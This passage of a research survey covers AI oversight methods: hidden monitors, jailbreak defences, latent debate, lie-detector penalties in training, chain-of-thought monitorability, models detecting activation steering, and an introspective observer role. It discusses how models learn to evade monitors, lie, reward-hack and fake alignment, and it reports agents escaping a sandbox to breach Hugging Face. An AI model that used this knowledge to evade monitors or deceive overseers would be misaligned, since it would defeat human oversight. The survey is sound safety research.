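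If the key leaked, attackers would know the monitor, and the provider would have to fine-tune the model again with a new key. Fine-tuning took about four GPU hours for this 7-billion-parameter model and would take far more for a leading commercial one. The results also do not cover attackers who can query the monitor. Blocking every flagged response would let them do so, so the method is better suited to silent logging and later investigation. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that hidden monitors could enforce rules that users would contest if they knew about them.

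### Helpfulness against harmlessness

*Adversarial Game Defense* (AGD; Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) is meant to limit the loss of usefulness that steering can cause. Its two players are small networks, both run by the provider, with one assigned to helpfulness and the other to harmlessness. They compete over the model's activations while it answers.

The method first finds 16 attention heads whose activations are hard to recognise as harmless. For each of these heads, one network proposes a change Δ₁ that makes classifiers more confident that the activation is helpful, and the other proposes a change Δ₂ that makes them more confident that it is harmless. In an inner loop, each network improves its own proposal without regard to the other. An outer loop then combines the proposals:

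h′ = h + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂

Each player's payoff is the confidence of its own classifiers minus 0.2 times the confidence of its rival's. The payoffs don't have to sum to zero, so a change can sometimes benefit both players. The loops repeat until the payoffs nearly stop changing or 100 rounds have passed. Pan and colleagues describe the result as approaching a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only its own move. Their stopping rule doesn't establish this, because payoffs can also level off when the search is stuck.

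The game is the second of three stages. The first corrects attention weights that look abnormal, and the third uses a second model, fine-tuned for safety, to adjust the choice of each token. The researchers tested the method against four kinds of jailbreak, with 50 prompts each. GPT-4 graded the responses for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the published success rates, averaged over the four kinds.

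| Version | Vicuna | Guanaco | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94% | 92% | 15.5% |
| All three stages | 0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| One update instead of the game | 1.5% | 13.5% | 3% |
| No adjustment of head activations | 1.5% | 19% | 3.5% |
| No guidance from the safety model | 75.5% | 74.5% | 8.5% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, which had little safety training, most of the protection comes from the third stage, which chooses tokens rather than editing activations. The game makes a clear difference only on Guanaco. The game may also preserve some usefulness. On a ten-point instruction-following test, Llama 2 scored 5.70 without a defence, 4.99 with the third stage alone and 5.34 with the full method. On the other two models, the full method scored within 0.01 of SafeDecoding, the earlier defence on which the third stage is based.

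The attack prompts came from an earlier study, so none were designed to defeat Adversarial Game Defense. The equilibrium gives no guarantee against an attacker's best response, because it balances two of the provider's own goals and the attacker is not a player. Each result of 0 successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The defence adds about 40% to the time per token.

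### A critic and a mitigator

A method presented at the 2026 conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (EACL) plays its game before the model is in use. Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *ARREST*, start with a base model, which has had little or no safety training, and the chat version that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. They use probes to find the layer where the two models' activations differ most. There they train two networks against each other. The mitigator edits the base model's activations, and the critic tries to distinguish the edited activations from those of the chat model. If G(h) is the edited activation and ĥ the chat model's activation for the same request, the mitigator's loss is

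L = L_adv + λ‖G(h) − ĥ‖²

The first term is low when the mitigator fools the critic, and the second is low when the edited activation is close to the chat model's. A second version also pulls the activations towards those from prompts that end in a refusal and away from those from prompts that end in compliance. The language model's weights do not change. The same approach can target false answers, with ĥ taken from the base model after it has been given the correct answer. On one set of trivia questions, this raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 12.6% to 46.7%.

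The safety results are harder to interpret because the two measures conflict. One counts an attack as successful if none of more than 200 standard refusal phrases appear in the response. The other uses a small GPT model to judge whether the response is a "soft refusal", which declines by explaining or warning. On one benchmark, the second version cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-2-7B from 84% to 46% and raised soft refusals from 15% to 80%. The two final rates add up to 126%, so at least 26% of the responses counted as both successful attacks and soft refusals.

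The list of phrases therefore makes the method look worse than it is, as Dasgupta and colleagues argue. But the chat model had an attack success rate of 0.2% on the same benchmark, and across four models and four benchmarks it had a lower rate than the mitigator in 15 of 16 comparisons. Anyone who can train the mitigator already has the chat model, so the reason to use the mitigator would be that they prefer gentler refusals. In 11 of 12 tests of generalisation, mitigators trained on a different benchmark allowed fewer successful attacks than the one trained on the benchmark being tested. This is odd because training on similar prompts should help, so the two kinds of test may not have been run in the same way.

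Only the mitigator runs when the model is in use, so an attacker faces a fixed edit. Training with the critic does not show how well that edit would withstand someone who had studied it. The tests used standard benchmark prompts and did not include an adaptive attacker.

### Arguments between layers

Some research describes a conflict inside a model without any opponents. *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) treats activations as "arguments" for or against a claim. The model reads the claim followed by the words "The statement is True or False:", and the method takes the activations at the last five or six tokens of the prompt in every layer except the last. It multiplies each activation by the matrix the model normally uses to score output tokens, then compares the scores for "True" and "False". This gives each activation a strength τ between −1 and 1, which is positive if the activation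 supports the claim and negative if it attacks it.

The method then passes these strengths along a simple graph, from left to right within each layer and from the end of one layer to the end of the next. If E is the total strength arriving at an argument, its new strength is

σ = tanh(E) + τ(1 − tanh|E|)

Suppose an argument mildly supports the claim, with τ = 0.4, and its neighbour contributes a strength of −0.5. Then tanh(−0.5) ≈ −0.46, and σ ≈ −0.46 + 0.4 × 0.54 ≈ −0.25, so the argument now opposes the claim. The method predicts the model's answer from the sign of σ for the final argument in the graph.

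These predictions matched the real answers 83.6% of the time for the first model, 92.4% for the second and 96.6% for the third, averaged over six datasets. Averaging the strengths instead gave 80.0%, 90.8% and 90.0%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not significantly more faithful than simpler ones, such as probing each layer.

They also used the debate to predict which answers were false. A classifier that combined several features of the debate had an average AUROC of 0.82, the same as an existing method that reads activations directly. The most useful single feature was how much the strengths varied before the debate, with an AUROC of 0.77. After the debate, the same measure scored 0.71, and the number of attacks between arguments scored only 0.58. Disagreement among activations, especially in the middle layers, seems to signal error, but the debate itself adds little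 to the prediction.

Matching the model's answers does not show that the debate reflects its computation. When Chen and colleagues used a different tool to translate activations into "True" and "False", average agreement with the model on three datasets rose from 86.6% to 93.2%, but the AUROC for detecting false answers fell from 0.87 to 0.67. They suggest that the second tool, which is trained to match the final layer, may distort middle-layer information about whether the claim is true.

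Chen and colleagues call the arguments between layers metaphorical. A player in a game chooses among moves and gains or loses from the outcome. For example, an attacker changes prompts when the provider changes its monitor. A middle layer that favours "False" doesn't choose moves or gain or lose from the outcome, and training adjusted all the layers to reduce the same loss. Strong disagreement between layers may be a good reason to check an answer, but it is not evidence that part of the model is working against another part or against the overseer.

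### Debating what activations mean

Real opponents can also argue about activations. Some safety researchers propose to settle questions such as "Is this model scheming?" through structured challenge, because no one has a set of correct answers for checking a probe or a steering vector. The two sides start with rival explanations of the same behaviour, work out what each implies, and together look for an experiment where the predicted results differ. They run it, update their views, and repeat the process on any remaining disagreement.

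Suppose a model obeys harmful requests more often when told its answers will be used for training. It might be protecting its goals from being changed, or it might be doing what it thinks the researchers expect. An experimenter can test which by varying the consequences of refusal while keeping the apparent expectations the same, then doing the reverse. If steering, fine-tuning and changes to the prompt all favour the same explanation, the agreement is less likely to come from a fault in one technique. Under the proposal, each side also records how much computation it spent, because enough searching could turn up an experiment that supports almost any interpretation.

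In a first trial on this question, a single research team investigated both explanations. The trial tested the experiments but not the adversarial part, in which one person tries to refute a conclusion that another wants to defend.

The proposal faces a harder problem if the debaters are AI systems. Critics of debate as a safety method object that access to another model's weights and activations lets a debater expose deception but gives it no reason to. The developer would already have to know that the debater will try to win honestly, or at least that it won't cooperate with the model it is examining. A debater trained to find deception would also learn its developers' definition of deception, and could miss whatever falls outside it. Defenders reply that training one model to expose another may be solvable, and that the method need only work on systems capable enough to help with the next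 stage of safety research. The critics accept that the method would catch some deception, but doubt that anyone can say in advance at what level of capability it would stop working.

Experiments reduce the judge's need to trust the debaters but do not remove it. If a debater claims that suppressing a direction changes the model's behaviour, the judge can repeat the test with random directions for comparison. But a debater can leave out an experiment that went against its side, and the judge may not learn of it unless an opponent has the skill to find it and a reason to bring it up.

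## How the overseen model can respond to its overseer

An overseen model can respond to oversight through training or during a single run. If a monitor's verdict affects the reward, training may produce a model that behaves better, or one whose bad behaviour the monitor no longer detects. A developer can avoid this effect by keeping the monitor out of the reward. During a single run the weights stay fixed, but the model may detect that someone has edited its activations. Developers can't rule this out in the same way, because steering only works if the model's later layers can read the edit.

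### A monitor in the reward

A developer who trains a model by reinforcement learning and wants less cheating can subtract from the reward a penalty based on a monitor's score:

J = E[r − λm]

Here r is the reward for the task, m is the monitor's score for the same answer, λ sets the size of the penalty, and E is the average over the model's answers. The model can increase J by behaving better, which leaves the monitor less to detect, or by lowering the monitor's score without behaving better. The table uses invented numbers for a model that writes code and can cheat on the tests.

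| Behaviour | Task reward r | Monitor score m | J when λ = 0.2 | J when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Cheating that the monitor detects | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Cheating that the monitor misses | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

Once λ exceeds 0.375, an honest attempt scores higher than detectable cheating. But undetected cheating beats honesty by 0.3 whatever the penalty, because the monitor gives both the same score. A larger λ therefore can't make honesty the best solution. The outcome depends on whether training finds undetected cheating.

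A model can learn to evade its monitor during training without any intention to deceive. Suppose the model cheats in 40 of 1,000 answers and the monitor happens to miss two of them. Those two get the highest scores, so the next update makes similar answers more likely. This can happen even if the model has no information about the monitor, just as bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic through selection alone.

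A more accurate monitor leaves fewer such accidents to learn from, and a training method that explores less finds fewer of them. An easier task also helps, because an honest attempt then gets nearly as much reward as cheating. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, equal to β times the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. If honest answers in the example have a divergence of 1 and undetected cheating has a divergence of 5, then at λ = 1 honesty scores 0.6 − β and cheating scores 0.9 − 5β, so honesty scores higher when β is above 0.075. But if the reference model already cheated in ways the monitor missed, the penalty would protect the cheating.

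### When a lie detector makes a model honest

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested these influences at FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

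They trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples to detect lies from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They simulated a cheap labeller who prefers the deceptive answers, and a careful one who reviews any answer the probe flags. An undetected lie is worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. False alarms only take up the reviewer's time, because a truthful answer is still worth 1 after review.

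With these values, if the detector catches a share t of all lies, a lie told at random is worth 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average, which is less than 1 whenever t is above one third. Above that rate, a model gains from lying only if it learns which lies the detector tends to miss.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. In DPO, the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset and never tries out its own. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts.

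| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose sharply to over 85% of answers once the detector caught fewer than about three-quarters of lies. Random lying would not have increased reward at most of these catch rates, so the models had apparently learned which lies would succeed. With DPO, lying stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates and increased only gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a model trained with DPO could learn that labellers often preferred lies, but not how to tailor a lie to the detector, because it was trained on only one pair of answers per question.

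The penalty for moving away from the reference model mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a catch rate of around 70%, lying fell towards zero as the penalty's weight, β, rose, but when β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a catch rate of around 90%, β made much less difference. Catching more lies also meant flagging more truthful answers, 1% of them at a catch rate of 91% compared with 0.1% at 68%. A developer who chose the threshold with fewer false positives to save on reviews could therefore end up with a model that lies most of the time.

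Some of the honesty may have come from the reward model's limitations. When Cundy and Gleave used a more powerful reward model, GRPO generally produced more lying at the same catch rate. They infer that the ordinary reward model had missed the few lies that succeeded. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so they might pick up on those lies. But lie detectors also tend to be more accurate with larger models, and the experiments with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend. All of these models had already been trained to be honest, and the study used only one dataset.

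The detector read the original model's activations on each answer, not those of the model being trained, so the trained models evaded it through what they wrote. The experiment does not show whether a penalty based on a model's own activations would change how that model represents a lie. Jozdien and Jermyn disagreed about a similar question for latent adversarial training. The experiment does show that evasion can be incomplete. Many of the lies from the GRPO model in the second row scored below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

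### Detection only, or training as well

The case for keeping monitors out of training is that a monitor's failure to fire is useful evidence only if nobody has trained the model against that monitor. If a probe never fires after 10,000 updates against it, the model may have become honest, or the probe may have stopped working. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) recommends lie detectors mainly for pre-release checks of whether a model deceives its evaluators. It also supports using them in training if they prove robust to that pressure, but says that "the research is not there yet".

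Cundy and Gleave are more willing to use detectors in training. They recommend a detector that catches over 90% of lies, a training method with little exploration, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model, and additional monitors that are not used for labelling. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by using a linear probe for it to help choose among candidate answers. They also cite Baker and colleagues, who penalised chains of thought that showed a plan to cheat and found that the model changed its reasoning to avoid setting off the monitor. Neither result settles whether to use detectors in training, because the outcome depends on the monitor and on how hard the training pushes against it.

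A held-out monitor can help distinguish honesty from evasion. Suppose monitors A and B each flag 20% of a model's answers before training, and the developer penalises only what A flags. If A's rate falls to 1% while B's falls only to 18%, the model has probably learned to evade A. If both rates fall to 1%, the model may have become more honest, or the two monitors may share a weakness. B should therefore differ from A in its examples, layer or method.

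The developer also has to avoid using B to make training decisions. If B reveals a problem and the developer adds B's score to the reward, B is no longer independent. Even using B to choose between training runs makes it somewhat less useful, because a developer who tries 20 recipes and keeps the one with the fewest alarms from B has selected partly for models that evade B. This selection is far weaker than thousands of updates against B's score, but a developer who repeats it often enough should expect B to become less reliable.

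Monitors can also watch training without scoring it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes activation probes as the first layer of a system that covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement-learning runs. Other models then examine the reasoning, tool use and full transcript, and the system alerts people if they may need to intervene. OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack in which its own agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The new safeguards raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test does not show how much the probes contributed, and OpenAI already knew what had happened when it built the new system.

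### Hiding reasoning from graders

The same problem arises with chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares them to activations because training does not directly supervise either one. Both may therefore contain things that training rewards the model for leaving out of its final answer, such as an intent to misbehave. If a grader also scored the reasoning, the model could get a higher reward by leaving such things out of its reasoning too.

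OpenAI normally hides chains of thought from the automated graders that score a model's work during reinforcement learning, but some graders accidentally saw them during part of the training of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that this mistake did not damage monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with the company's analysis. This is mildly reassuring about accidents, but it does not show that a developer could safely grade reasoning on purpose throughout training.

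Hiding the reasoning may not be enough to preserve its value. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied monitorability indirectly by measuring how much a model can do without writing its reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Models that were better at predicting text did more without written reasoning, as did models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve.

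A developer therefore has to keep checking whether a monitor still works. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Developers could check an activation monitor in a similar way by regularly running the partly trained model on examples of known misbehaviour and measuring how many the monitor still catches.

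### Can a model notice an edit?

A model with fixed weights can respond only to what happens in the current run. Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic, which Ferrara cites, used concept injection, in which researchers add a vector for a concept, such as "bread", while the model is doing something unrelated, then ask whether it has noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then among Anthropic's most advanced models, noticed about one injection in five, according to Brodsky's IBM article *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*. In some other trials, a model seemed confused and described sensations such as "dust" or "light" that nobody had mentioned. Those models date from 2025, so the rate is now mostly of historical interest.

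A yes-or-no question is a weak test, because an injection might make the model more inclined to answer yes. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, therefore asked the model where the change was. Their prompt contains ten labelled tokens. In some runs they add a concept vector to the residual stream at one of the ten, and in others they change nothing. The model must name the label of the changed token, or answer "none" if nothing was changed. They read its choice from the scores for the first output token, so the model has no earlier output to use as a clue. The table averages the results over six ways of labelling the tokens.

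| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Picking a position at random would succeed 10% of the time. The results varied a lot with the labels. When Llama had to use digits in a shuffled order, it reported a change in 87% of the runs that had none. The conditions also favoured detection, because Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the best accuracy in earlier trials, then kept the 300 concepts that had worked best. Ferrara did not select interventions this way and found that open models of similar size had almost no ability to report changes. A model may therefore detect some edits well and others not at all.

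The study also traces how a change in the activations becomes an answer. Zou and colleagues compared each injected run with a clean run of the same text and swapped the outputs of selected attention heads between them. They found two groups:

- **Gate heads**, in the middle layers, influence whether the model reports a change. The researchers selected 32 of them in each model for each direction of the swap, about 3 to 4% of all its attention heads. Putting their outputs from an injected run into a clean run produced more false reports, and the reverse swap suppressed correct ones.
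- **Router heads**, in a later layer, help to select the position. Each model has only one or two. They attend to the token just after the injected one, and redirecting their attention often changed which position the model named.

When the researchers restored the gate heads to their clean values, the model tended to answer "none" even when the router heads still carried the right position. An overseer therefore can't treat the answer "none" as proof that the model's activations contain no trace of the edit.

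### Noticing is different from resisting

A model can report an edit just by carrying information about it to the answer, but to resist the edit it has to cancel the effect on everything else the later layers compute. Later layers sometimes compensate for an edit, and they can do so even when the model can't report it.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) separates the two abilities experimentally. The researchers fine-tuned seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect and identify steering vectors. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from training, with no false alarms in clean runs. Detection of new kinds of vector depended strongly on how closely their directions matched those of the training vectors. However, the trained models were easier to steer, and their susceptibility on a set of factual questions rose by 4 to 25 percentage points. Even without steering,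 they complied with harmful requests more often, by up to 22 percentage points. The detection training had evidently weakened some of their safety training and had not taught them to counteract an edit.

A model that detects steering might conclude that it is in an experiment and behave as it thinks the experimenters want. This is a particular problem for auditors who use steering to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, because the model could detect the steering and infer that it is being tested.

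Comparing the edit with random directions may not rule this out. In the study by Zou and colleagues, models often located concept vectors but located random vectors of the same size less often than chance. If a model behaves differently under a meaningful edit than under a random one, the reason may be that it detected the meaningful one. Vectors for unrelated concepts would be a better comparison if the model detects them about as often as the edit being tested. An auditor could measure this by asking the model about the edits in separate runs.

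### Training a model to report on itself

Developers can train a model to help with oversight instead of trying to hide oversight from it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, from November 2026, adds a role called the observer to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the user and the assistant. An overseer can ask the observer at any point what the assistant did or will do. For example, when the assistant falsely claims to have run some code, it may repeat the claim if the user asks, while the observer reports that no code ran.

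The observer is the same network as the assistant. It can use the stored results of the computation that produced the answer, whereas an outside monitor has only the text. The program leaves the observer's questions and answers out of the assistant's context, so they don't influence the rest of the conversation.

Training began with two kinds of question. For predictions, the researchers sampled five of the assistant's responses to a prompt and had another model write a question and answer about them. The observer had to answer the question after seeing the prompt but not the responses. For explanations, the researchers instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to identify the trait from the conversation without seeing the instruction.

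In a second stage, the researchers use reinforcement learning to train the observer to reason before it answers. For some questions, the observer must estimate how likely the assistant would be to show a certain behaviour if someone edited the prompt. The researchers estimate the true probability q by sampling the assistant, and penalise the observer's estimate p by (p − q)². An estimate of 80% when the true probability is 60% gets a penalty of 0.04. For other questions, the observer must pick out a property of the assistant's response from alternatives based on four other models' responses, so describing a typical model is not enough. Throughout both stages, extra training keeps the assistant's own answers close to the original model's.

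The researchers tested the observer on sycophancy, lies told under pressure, reward hacking, false claims by the assistant about itself or its work, and answers influenced by irrelevant values. The table gives average AUROCs on these tests for answers without reasoning.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Similar training for the assistant, with no separate role | 0.877 |
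| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The observer had its largest advantage on sycophancy and on answers influenced by irrelevant values. It did slightly worse than the best alternative on lies told under pressure. The reward-hacking test had only 40 examples. The study doesn't compare the observer with a chain-of-thought monitor, because none of the assistant's transcripts included written reasoning.

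The researchers take the last row as evidence that access to the assistant's computation helps. But both of those models also did worse than an outside model that had received none of the observer's training, so some of the gap could come from the models themselves or from how they responded to the training. The observer may also have learned to predict what the assistant usually does without reading its internal states. The researchers suggest testing this by changing those states directly, as in concept injection.

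Reasoning before answering did not improve the observer's results. With reasoning, reinforcement learning raised its average AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as a larger outside model, GLM-5.3, but well below the 0.907 the observer reached without reasoning. The researchers suspect that the answer format caused the gap. Without reasoning, they could score the exact probabilities the observer gave to each answer, while a reasoned answer ended in a rounder figure such as 20%.

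Training the observer also changed the assistant. When the researchers repeated the tests on the new assistant, every other method improved on average. Asking the assistant about its behaviour now gave an AUROC of 0.892, close to the observer's 0.899. The researchers do not know why. The assistant's behaviour may have become easier to recognise, its activations may have become easier to decode, or the observer's skill at reporting may have carried over to the assistant.

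This coupling is also the method's main weakness. If training the observer can change the assistant, a misaligned assistant might make the observer misaligned too. Unlike a linear probe, which computes the same weighted sum whatever the model is trying to do, the observer must report accurately using the network that may be deceiving the overseer. The researchers therefore advise developers not to reward the assistant based on the observer's reports, since that could teach it to evade the observer.

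FAR.AI built a model that shows how such a failure could escape ordinary tests. It judges the safety of nearly all answers accurately, but it always rates its own answers to requests for help with biological weapons as safe, even though the prompt doesn't identify who wrote them. An observer with a similar blind spot could have an excellent average AUROC, because the questions used to train and test it would rarely cover the subject on which it was unreliable. The introspective-oversight researchers have not yet tested their observer on models deliberately trained to hide an objective.
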